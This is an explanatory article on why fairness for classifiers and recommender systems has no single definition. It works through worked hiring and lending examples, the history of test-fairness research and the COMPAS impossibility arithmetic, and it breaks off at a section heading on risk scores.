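# Why fairness has no single definition in recommendation and classification, and how context changes the criterion

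## What does it mean to measure the fairness of a classifier or a recommender?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems treat people fairly when they sort, score or rank them. Some of these systems help banks decide on loans, courts decide on bail, or employers find job candidates. Researchers have proposed dozens of numerical tests of fairness, but many of them conflict, so the same system, run on the same data, can pass one test and fail another.

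### What a classifier does

A classifier sorts cases into classes. A bank might use one to decide on loan applications. The bank has facts about each applicant, called features, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. The classifier has learned from the records of earlier borrowers how these features relate to repayment. It uses a new applicant's features to calculate a risk score, a number that estimates how likely an outcome is for one person, in this case repayment. The bank then chooses a threshold for approving loans. If the threshold is 0.8, an applicant who scores 0.85 gets the loan and one who scores 0.75 does not. A stricter or more generous bank could use the same scores with a different threshold.

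Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 700 would repay and 300 would not. Each application falls into one of four cells.

| | Would repay (700) | Would not repay (300) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank lends (690) | 630 true positives | 60 false positives |
| Bank refuses (310) | 70 false negatives | 240 true negatives |

The "positive" class is the one a classifier is built to detect, whether or not that outcome is good for the person. In lending, a positive prediction benefits the applicant. In a bail decision, the positive class is "likely to reoffend", and a false positive can mean jail for someone who would not have reoffended.

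The usual rates are all fractions built from these cells, and they differ mainly in their denominators. The base rate is the share of people for whom the outcome is true, 700 of 1,000, or 70%. The true positive rate is the share of good borrowers who get a loan, 630 of 700, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of bad borrowers who get one, 60 of 300, or 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of the bank's loans that are repaid, 630 of 690, or about 91%. Mistakes over denominators are common even in good reference works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate with everyone marked positive as the denominator, which here would give 60 of 690, or about 9%. That is actually one minus the positive predictive value, and the confusion matters because some of the best-known disputes in the field depend on the difference between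 these two quantities.

In practice, the bottom row of the table is partly guesswork, because a bank never learns whether the 310 people it refused would have repaid.

### What a recommender system does

A recommender system selects and ranks items for each user. On a hiring website, the user may be an employer who needs a software engineer, and the items are candidates. The system estimates each candidate's relevance, meaning how well the candidate suits the employer, then ranks the candidates by that estimate and shows the top few. Music and film services do the same with songs and films.

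*Fairness in Information Access Systems*, by Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, treats recommenders and search engines together and lists reasons fairness is harder to define for them than for classifiers. These systems output rankings. Relevance is often personal, so there may be no single right answer for everyone. Users also respond to what they see. Finally, several parties have a stake in the result, such as employers looking for good candidates and candidates hoping to be noticed.

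The Probability Ranking Principle, from research on document search, is an old justification for sorting by relevance. It holds that ordering items by their probability of relevance gives the user the most useful list. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) points out that the principle is based only on the user's benefit, which raised few concerns when the items were library books but raises more when they are people looking for work.

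Candidates have reason to care about their place in a list because no two can share it. A bank could in principle lend to every applicant who clears its threshold, but only one candidate can stand first, as *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) notes. The first place is also worth far more than the tenth. Eye-tracking studies of where people look on a screen have repeatedly found that readers of web search results concentrate on the top left of the page. Researchers call this effect position bias, and *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines it for a given position as the fraction of users who examine the item there. Researchers can measure it directly with eye-tracking, or indirectly by swapping items between positions and observing how clicks change. An item's exposure is the expected attention it receives from the positions at which the system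 shows it.

Singh and Joachims use six job applicants to show how much sorting by relevance can magnify a small difference. Three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, an average gap of 0.03. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the first three places and the women in the last three. If attention at place *j* falls off as 1/log₂(1 + *j*), a common convention, the six places are worth 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. The men then receive 2.13 units of exposure in total and the women 1.17, which is about 45% less, although the paper puts the shortfall at 30%.

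The logarithm is an assumption about how people read a list, and it does not hold for every screen. Streaming services show carousels, rows of titles that the viewer can swipe sideways. In *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026) analysed the gaze of 87 people choosing films from ten rows of fifteen, with five films of each row visible at a time. Attention fell from the top rows to the bottom ones, much as in web search, but this pattern did not hold when people swiped sideways. Even among films that people were recorded looking at, the chance of a click varied with position, though some of this variation may reflect appeal, because each row ran from better-known to lesser-known films. In *Riding the Carousel* (2025), another eye-tracking analysis, viewers started at the top left and favoured the top two rows, but browsed from right to left after a swipe.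 An auditor who applies a curve from web search to a film service may therefore misjudge how much attention each film gets.

### Turning "fair" into a quantity

None of the numbers so far is a measure of fairness. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) compares fairness to socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers have to infer such things from what they can count, and each step of the inference adds an assumption. Even measuring height requires a few, such as whether to include shoes and how to measure someone who uses a wheelchair. For less tangible things, the assumptions can do real damage. Some US health systems chose patients for extra care with a model that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for it. Black patients often had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so less was spent on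 them and the model passed them over.

A fairness measure has to settle at least who is compared, on what, and given what else.

Fairness is usually measured for a protected group, meaning one that the law shields from discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. Researchers often use the term more loosely, for any group whose treatment they want to check. Even with a legal list, an auditor has to decide whether to check combinations of groups. Separate checks by race and by sex can miss a company that promotes Black men and white women at healthy rates but never promotes a Black woman. In a recommender that suggests job candidates to employers, an auditor can also choose whether to check that male and female candidates get similar exposure (provider-side fairness) or that small employers get lists as good as those of large ones (user-side fairness).

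A fairness measure may compare decisions, errors, scores or shares of attention. It often also depends on a choice about what counts as the true outcome. If a court's risk tool defines reoffending as a new arrest, someone who commits a crime and is never caught counts as not having reoffended.

"Given what else" is the least obvious part and causes most of the difficulty. Suppose the bank's 1,000 applicants form two groups of 500, and 400 people in group A would repay a loan, compared with 300 in group B. In group A, the bank lends to 360 of those who would repay and 20 of those who would not. In group B, it lends to 270 and 40. Three auditors can all count correctly and get different results. The first compares the groups separately for people who would repay and people who would not, and finds no difference, because the loan rates are 90% and 20% in both groups. The second compares all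 applicants and finds that the bank lends to 76% of group A and 62% of group B. The third compares only people who got loans and finds that 95% of them repay in group A and 87% in group B.

The same choice comes up with rankings. One can compare the exposure of male and female applicants directly, or check whether each group's exposure is proportional to its relevance. If the women's average relevance had also been 45% lower, their exposure would have been proportional to it, but the direct comparison would still have shown the same gap.

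Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a compact general form that fits many of the criteria:

E[*c*(*X*) | *G* = a] − E[*c*(*X*) | *G* = b] = 0

*X* stands for a person's features, *G* for the person's group, and *c* for what the auditor compares, such as whether the classifier outputs yes. The formula requires the average of *c* to be the same in both groups. "Given what else" is an extra condition written to the right of the bar, such as "among those who would repay".

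This form assumes that fairness means equality between groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) observes that most metrics do the same. Some philosophers think this leaves out a lot. On the non-comparative view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes alongside the comparative one, an algorithm can wrong a person simply by being inaccurate or obscure, however it treats everyone else. A bank that decided each application by coin toss would have the same lending rate and the same error rate in both groups, but its customers could still complain that its decisions were inaccurate.

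Jacobs and Wallach distinguish two kinds of disagreement about measuring fairness. In the first, which is technical, people agree on what fairness means but disagree about how best to measure it. In the second, people hold different ideas of fairness and each defend the formula that matches their own. Jacobs and Wallach think the well-known disputes in the field are mostly of the second kind, and that conducting them in mathematics hides a disagreement about values from the people it affects most.

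### The dispute over tests, 1966 to 1976

Many questions about measuring fairness first arose over tests used in hiring and university admissions. These tests came under suspicion as soon as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and by universities that took federal money. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. In 1966, Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if it consistently predicts worse results for the group's members than they go on to achieve. She compared admission test scores with later grades at three colleges and found little sign of such bias against Black students. The same year, Robert Guion called hiring unfair when people who are equally likely to succeed in a job are not equally likely to get it.

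Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test can meet Cleary's standard and still shut out a group even though many of its members would have done well. He wanted each group's share of places to follow its share of the people able to succeed. Richard Darlington then put the rival definitions into one notation, based on how strongly each allows a fair test to correlate with group membership. Suppose the correlation between group and real performance is 0.2, and the correlation between test and real performance is 0.5. Cleary's definition allows a correlation of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 between group and test, while Thorndike's allows 0.2. A third definition, under which the group may affect the score only through real performance, allows 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and a fourth allows none. The first three agree only if the test is perfect or the groups do not differ in performance. In *The New Definitions of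 Test Fairness in Selection*, Flaugher (1973) described four distinct models of fair selection for non-specialists.

Nancy Cole's *Bias in Selection* shows how the choice of fairness criterion affects applicants. In one example, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. About 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants could succeed, and a given test score predicts the same performance in either group.

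| What counts as fair | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest predicted performers (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Match each group's share of people able to succeed (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Give everyone able to succeed the same chance | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Add a fixed bonus for minority applicants (Darlington) | 20% | 20% |

The people and the test are the same in every row. Cole preferred the third rule partly because it puts the burden of a poor test on the college instead of the applicants. If a test predicts badly for one group, choosing the highest predicted performers tends to keep that group's members out, whereas her rule obliges the college to admit more of them until it finds a better test. In her examples, her rule lowered the expected success rate of those selected only modestly, at worst to 81% from 88% under a rule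 designed to suit employers.

Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added criteria in a 1976 special issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, but did not recommend them. They thought equalising rates between groups was unworkable and wanted selectors to state openly how much they valued each kind of result. Research nearly stopped after that issue. In 2001, Cole and a colleague wrote that there "were no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness". Practice developed separately from the research. In 1981 the US Employment Service began to grade job-seekers only against others of their own ethnic group, and Congress banned the method ten years later.

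Computer scientists took the subject up again around 2011. It became a large field after 2016, when journalists and the maker of COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, judged the score by different criteria and reached opposite conclusions about its fairness. Much of what followed was a rediscovery of earlier work. Hutchinson and Mitchell match Cole's 1973 rule to what is now called equality of opportunity, and one of Petersen and Novick's criteria to equalized odds. Marshall Jones anticipated fair ranking in 1973, when he proposed listing candidates once by test score and once by real performance, then checking whether a group had as many places near the top of the first list as near the top of the second.

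## Which fairness criteria are used for classifiers?

Most fairness criteria that computer scientists now apply to classifiers belong to three families, called independence, separation and sufficiency. To check them, an auditor needs at most each person's group, the classifier's output and the true outcome. Other criteria need more, such as a judgement about which people are alike or a theory of what causes what.

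One hiring example can illustrate all the criteria. An employer has 100 job applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 applicants are qualified, compared with 30 in group B. The employer's classifier selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
| Qualified but rejected | 12 | 6 |
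| Unqualified but selected | 8 | 14 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 32 | 56 |
| All selected | 56 | 38 |

In the formulas below, *G* is a person's group, *Y* is 1 if the person is qualified and 0 if not, and *Ŷ* is 1 if the classifier selects the person. P(… | …) is the probability of the event left of the bar among the people described to its right.

### Independence

Independence means that the decision has no statistical connection with the group. For a yes-or-no decision, this is demographic parity, also known as statistical parity:

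P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B)

Demographic parity would require the employer to select the same share of each group. It selects 56% of group A and 38% of group B, so it fails this criterion. Some auditors divide the two rates instead of subtracting them. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists a common version, the "80% rule", under which the disadvantaged group's rate must be at least 0.8 times the other group's. The ratio here is 0.68, so the employer fails this test too.

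Demographic parity rests on the moral idea that groups should share in jobs, loans or university places in proportion to their numbers. It is also practical because its formula does not include *Y*, so an auditor can check selection rates even if the record of who is qualified comes from the ratings of prejudiced managers.

The main objection to demographic parity is that an employer can satisfy it while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). Suppose the employer hires 47 people from each group, all of them qualified in group A but drawn at random in group B, where only about 14 of the 47 would be qualified. Demographic parity still holds exactly. This can happen unintentionally, because a classifier with little training data on group B may select in much the same way. Dwork, Hardt and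 colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe a malicious version, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group and later cites their poor results as a reason to stop hiring from it.

Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity can rule out perfect prediction. A classifier that selected exactly the 60 qualified applicants in group A and the 30 in group B would violate demographic parity. Equal selection rates would also leave the employer with fewer qualified recruits. With only the classifier's yes-or-no outputs, it could select 47 from each group by randomly dropping nine selected applicants from A and adding nine rejected ones from B. On average it would lose almost eight qualified people and gain about one, so 65 of its 94 recruits would be qualified instead of 72.

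A milder variant, conditional statistical parity, compares only people who match on factors deemed legitimate, such as holding a required licence. The result depends on which factors are included. If members of group B have had less chance to get the licence, including it hides that disadvantage.

### Separation

Separation compares people who have the same true outcome. Hardt and colleagues introduced its best-known form, equalized odds:

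P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0

Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate (*y* = 1) and the same false positive rate (*y* = 0). The employer's classifier meets both requirements, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each group. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so qualified people have the same chance of a positive prediction in both groups, but unqualified people may not.

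The names of these criteria can mislead. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), Mitchell, Potash and colleagues complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in the field. For example, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses "equal opportunity" for equal false positive rates.

Equal opportunity rests on the moral idea that someone who would do the job well, or repay the loan, should not have a worse chance because of their group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of equalized odds and other criteria about errors often speak of equal care for each group. Hardt and colleagues add an argument about incentives, similar to Cole's about college tests. They argue that a company loses little money by rejecting most of a small group that its classifier assesses inaccurately, and that requiring equal opportunity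 makes the company bear the cost of that inaccuracy.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to see what this would cost a lender. Their hypothetical lender made money on a borrower only if the borrower had more than an 82% chance of keeping up with all debts. They worked out the most profitable thresholds for Asian, white, Hispanic and black borrowers under five rules.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
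|---|---|
| Best threshold for each group, no fairness rule | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, black borrowers who would not have defaulted found it much harder to get a loan than others did. Demographic parity reversed this pattern. Equalized odds cost the lender over twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white borrowers, and the lender could not use that extra accuracy. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group". The lender also had to make some decisions at random, because no single threshold per group could equalise both error rates.

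Unlike demographic parity, both criteria depend on a trustworthy *Y*. If the managers' ratings are prejudiced, a classifier with equal error rates against those ratings can still have unequal error rates against the truth. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat a violation as a reason to investigate rather than proof of unfairness.

Error rates can also differ between groups when the predictions are made carefully. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine a forecaster who gives a wet city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and a dry city a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in the wet city and two in the dry one, so both forecasts match how often it rained. But on the sunny days, the forecast chance of rain had been 80% in the wet city and only 20% in the dry one. The wet city's mayor could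 complain that the high forecasts on sunny days hurt tourism, although nobody could have identified those days in advance.

### Sufficiency

The rain forecasts do satisfy sufficiency, which compares people who received the same output. For yes-or-no decisions, the usual criterion is predictive parity:

P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = B)

The classifier in the hiring example does not satisfy predictive parity. Of the applicants it selects, 48 of 56 (85.7%) are qualified in group A, but only 24 of 38 (63.2%) in group B. The false positive rate is 20% in both groups, but group B has more unqualified applicants, so the classifier selects 14 of its 70, compared with 8 of group A's 40.

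For a risk score *S*, the corresponding criterion is calibration within groups:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *g*) = *s*, for every score *s* and every group *g*

Calibration requires that among applicants with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% of those in each group be qualified. The moral idea is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Otherwise, an employer who knows of the difference has a reason to discount one group's scores, including those of its best members.

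A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity once the employer applies a threshold. Suppose it selects everyone who scores above 0.5, and all of them score either 0.9 or 0.6. In group A, 50 people score 0.9 and 10 score 0.6, while in group B, 10 score 0.9 and 50 score 0.6. Calibration then implies that 51 of the 60 people selected from A are qualified (85%), but only 39 of the 60 from B (65%). *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that sorting scores into a few bands, such as "high" and "low", can have the same effect.

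The best-known weakness of calibration is that a decision-maker can satisfy it while ignoring information about individuals. The employer could give all 100 applicants in group B a score of 0.3. These scores would be perfectly calibrated because 30 of the applicants are qualified, but with a threshold of 0.5 nobody from group B would get a job. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* likens lending that ignores such information to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

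Hardt and colleagues doubt sufficiency for a more basic reason. The most accurate score possible from the features and the group satisfies it automatically. They therefore see sufficiency as a sign that a score uses all the predictive value of group membership, which does not necessarily protect anyone from discrimination.

### Ignoring the group

Many people first think of a fair classifier as one that is not given the applicant's group, *G*. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness and write it as *Ŷ* = *f*(*X*), where the features *X* leave out *G*. The idea is appealing because an employer cannot hold a fact against someone without knowing it.

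When a classifier isn't given an applicant's group, their address, first language or school may still reveal it almost as well as a direct question, and the classifier can learn to use these features without anyone intending it. Leaving out the group can even create unfairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that knows only the car's colour will overcharge them. If it also knew each driver's race, it could adjust for the group's preference and use only what the colour indicates about aggression.

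Some researchers go further and try to remove information about demographic groups from inside the model. A neural network turns its input into internal features, a list of numbers that its last stage uses to make the prediction. Other software can often recover a patient's demographic group from the internal features of a medical imaging network, even if nobody gave the network that information. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing this information can create new bias.

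If a model's internal features have the same distribution in every group, so do its predictions, which satisfies demographic parity. When base rates differ between two groups, such a model must make errors, and the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates. In the hiring example, that minimum is 30 percentage points, even if the employer has perfect information about every applicant.

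Parikh and colleagues then tested removal on five standard datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. In their main comparison, they deleted half of one group's positive cases so that the base rates would clearly differ. On the Dutch dataset, removal cut the gap in selection rates from 0.30 to 0.01, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and the gap in positive predictive value from 0.27 to 0.63. The equalized-odds gap grew in four of the seven tasks and shrank in the other three, which were the two X-ray tasks and one that used COMPAS data. None of the methods removed the group completely.

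Another method did better by making the internal features match across groups only among people with the same true outcome, which leads to equalized odds instead of demographic parity. On the Dutch data, it reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.03 and kept nearly all of the model's accuracy. It ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model and 71% under full removal. However, it worsens calibration and can hide real differences between groups with the same outcome. For example, if one group's patients tend to have a more severe form of a disease, the matched features may no longer show it.

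### Individual fairness

Equal averages are little comfort to an applicant who loses out to someone no better. Dwork and colleagues proposed that similar people should receive similar treatment, whatever their group:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*x′*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *d* is the distance between two people for the task, from 0 if they are alike to 1 if they are very different. *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each possible decision about person *x*, and *D* measures how much two people's probabilities differ. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of selection may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The classifier has to use probabilities because a sharp threshold gives opposite decisions to people just above and just below it.

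An employer could satisfy the condition by giving everyone the same chance, which would be useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier that best serves the employer among those that meet the condition, and show that a computer can find it efficiently.

The weak point of this approach is that Dwork and colleagues take *d*, the measure of how similar two people are, as given. Someone has to decide, for example, how similar a recent graduate with top grades is to a person with ten years' experience and no degree. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public, and suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They also called justifying the availability of such a measure "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". No general method for constructing one has emerged. Hardt and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the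 original proposal, presented criteria based on error rates partly as a way to avoid needing one.

The choice of distance also determines how differently groups can be treated. If two groups are close under *d*, individual fairness keeps their selection rates close. If they are far apart, the rates can differ widely. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of the majority. A lender that wanted to avoid the minority could show a hostile advertisement to everyone with a low score. This would drive away most of the minority but few of the majority, while still treating people with similar scores alike.

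One remedy is to change the distance *d*. Dwork and colleagues describe a view of affirmative action on which test scores understate the potential of people who had fewer resources. On this view, the strongest members of the group with fewer resources are similar to the strongest members of the other group, despite their lower scores. This may well be right, but two people who disagree about affirmative action will then disagree about *d*, and the formula cannot resolve that disagreement.

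### Counterfactual fairness

All three families can miss differences that matter to fairness, as Hardt and colleagues show with two imagined lenders. One lender's best score uses group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, which looks like profiling. The other lender's best score uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and determines who repays. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that group, score and repayment are related in the same way in both cases. Any test that uses only those three quantities must therefore produce the same result for both lenders, even though many people would judge them differently.

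Kusner and colleagues try to capture the difference by looking at causes. A prediction about a member of group A is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to group B:

P(*Ŷ*(*G*←A) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ*(*G*←B) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = A)

The arrow means setting the group to a given value and letting everything that depends on it change too. This requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact about a person comes about. The analyst first infers the person's background factors, such as talent, from what is known, then switches the group in the model and recalculates the features and the prediction. Suppose an applicant from group A went to a famous school, but with the same talent would probably have gone to a weaker one as a member of group B. A classifier that rewards the school fails the test. The moral idea is that people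 should not be treated worse because of their group membership, even indirectly through the disadvantages it has already caused them.

The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only features that group membership does not affect, but there may be very few. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 US law students. They believed that race and sex affected both entrance test scores and earlier grades, which left no usable features. They therefore estimated a hidden quantity, "knowledge", which they assumed was independent of race and sex, and used it to predict grades. The typical error was about 6% larger than that of a model that used all the data, or about 5% larger in a version with stronger assumptions.

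The fairness of those predictions depends on whether the causal model was right, and data cannot fully settle this. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable would not identify the true one. An analyst who thinks race affects test scores only through schooling will draw a different model from one who thinks the test itself is biased. Some scholars doubt that race or sex can count as causes at all. In medicine, even the meaning of the comparison may be unclear because, as Parikh and colleagues point out, changing a patient's demographic group may also change the patient's anatomy and how a disease appears.

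Researchers also disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. A predictor that uses only factors independent of the group will produce the same distribution of predictions in each group, which satisfies demographic parity. One paper concluded that the two criteria are basically the same, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. At the least, satisfying demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. An employer who picks 47 qualified people from group A and 47 people at random from group B satisfies demographic parity, but a qualified person's chances of being picked depend on their group.

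### Fairness over many subgroups

Most of the twenty measures that Bian and You compare handle only one protected attribute at a time. They can therefore miss unfairness to a combined group, such as Black women, which Kearns and colleagues call fairness gerrymandering. An auditor cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues limit the check to subgroups that a simple rule can define from protected attributes, and require for each subgroup *g*:

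P(*g*) × |P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *g*) − P(*Ŷ* = 1)| ≤ γ

One criterion limits how far each subgroup's selection rate can differ from the overall rate. The difference, multiplied by the subgroup's share of the population, must not exceed a small tolerance γ. A second version does the same for false positive rates. Multiplying by size stops chance results in tiny subgroups from counting as discrimination, but it also leaves small minorities with little protection. If γ is 0.01, a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population can have a selection rate 50 percentage points below the overall rate and still pass.

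Finding the worst-treated subgroup is difficult, because 18 yes-or-no attributes already allow 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is as hard as a well-known learning problem for which, under standard assumptions, no method is both fast and always reliable. The two problems are connected because treating a subgroup unusually makes the classifier's decisions easier to predict from protected attributes, so an auditor can look for the subgroup by trying to predict the decisions. Ordinary machine-learning methods often do this well enough in practice. Kearns and colleagues set a learner against an automated auditor that repeatedly searched for the worst violation. On crime data with 18 protected attributes, the learner found classifiers that were still useful and had roughly equal false positive rates across the subgroups. According to *Fairness of Explanations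 in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a later study by the same team found that common methods for making classifiers fair often passed checks on each attribute separately but left substantial violations in combined groups.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed the equivalent for risk scores, called multicalibration:

|P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *C*) − *s*| ≤ α, for every score *s* and every set of people *C* in a large collection

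The collection contains every sufficiently large set that a computation of limited complexity can pick out from the data, including sets unrelated to any protected group. This prevents an employer from giving everyone in group B a score of 0.3. Suppose 20 of those applicants hold a relevant certificate and 15 of the 20 are qualified. A simple rule can identify the certificate holders, and 0.3 is far from their true rate of 75%, so the employer has to score them separately.

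Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can adjust any predictor to satisfy multicalibration without losing accuracy. Finding the adjustments can take a lot of computation, for much the same reason as the audits of Kearns and colleagues. Multicalibration covers only bias that arises while a model learns from its data, not bias in the data itself. If past managers wrongly marked good applicants from group B as unqualified, a multicalibrated score will accurately reproduce their judgements.

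## Why can a classifier not satisfy all the criteria at once?

The best-known clash between fairness criteria concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which many US courts use for decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and Northpointe's software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 without using the defendant's race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police had arrested them for a new offence within two years. The figures below come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score of 5 or more, labelled medium or high by Northpointe, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

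| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Had a higher-risk rating | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Higher-risk rating among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Low-risk rating among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended among those with a higher-risk rating (positive predictive value) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

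ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk rating, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than their black counterparts to have a low one. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Northpointe pointed to the last row of the table, where a higher-risk rating was right about equally often in both groups. ProPublica answered that this was how the score looked to its customers, mainly judges, and that it looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

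Chouldechova (2017) checked the rival claims on ProPublica's data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and found that both held. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or higher. But its error rates differed between the groups across the range of cut-offs, including the stricter ones that ProPublica's critics preferred.

Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates affect the penalties people receive. If people with a high rating get one penalty and everyone else gets a lighter one, the groups' average penalties differ by the gap in error rates times the difference between the two penalties. Suppose a court jailed everyone with a higher-risk rating for 30 days and released the rest. Among people who would not have reoffended, black defendants would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail and white defendants seven.

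### The equation behind the dispute

A short piece of arithmetic explains how both sides could be right. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The outcome is true for *pN* of them, and the classifier marks TPR × *pN* of these as positive, where TPR is the true positive rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) then fixes how many mistakes come with them, because there are 1 − PPV wrong positives for every PPV right ones. Dividing the mistakes by the (1 − *p*)*N* people for whom the outcome is false gives the false positive rate (FPR):

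FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For COMPAS, the first factor in the equation, the odds of reoffending, is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. With equal PPV and TPR in both groups, COMPAS would have had a false positive rate 63% higher for black defendants. The actual rate was 91% higher, mainly because COMPAS also identified a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended (72%, against 52% of the white defendants who did). The difference in base rates therefore explains much of the gap that ProPublica found, but not all of it. When PPV is equal and base rates differ, the groups can have different false positive rates, different false negative rates or both.

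*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica built its dataset incorrectly and so overstated the base rate, putting the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The mistake hardly affected the error rates, which are calculated among people with the same outcome, but it inflated the predictive values. By the equation, the overall PPV would fall from 61% to about 52%. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's main finding less than the figures Northpointe relied on, but the criteria still conflict as long as the groups' corrected base rates differ.

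In the hiring example, the base rates are 60% in group A and 30% in group B. The employer's classifier has equal error rates in both groups but a higher PPV in A (85.7%, against 63.2% in B). Suppose the employer wants to raise B's PPV to 85.7% while still selecting 80% of B's qualified applicants. The equation gives a false positive rate for B of 0.429 × 0.167 × 0.8, or 5.7%, against 20% in A. The employer could then wrongly select only four of B's 70 unqualified applicants, while it wrongly selects eight of A's 40. If B's false positive rate stayed at 20%, the employer would select 14 unqualified applicants from B, and B's PPV could not exceed 68% even if the employer also selected all 30 qualified ones.

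The equation has one exception, which occurs when the classifier never selects an unqualified person. PPV is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever the base rates. An employer who selected 48 qualified people from A, 24 from B and nobody else would satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds while missing a fifth of the qualified applicants. The groups would still differ in the share of rejected applicants who were qualified, which would be 12 of 52 in A (23%) and 6 of 76 in B (8%).

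### The theorem for risk scores

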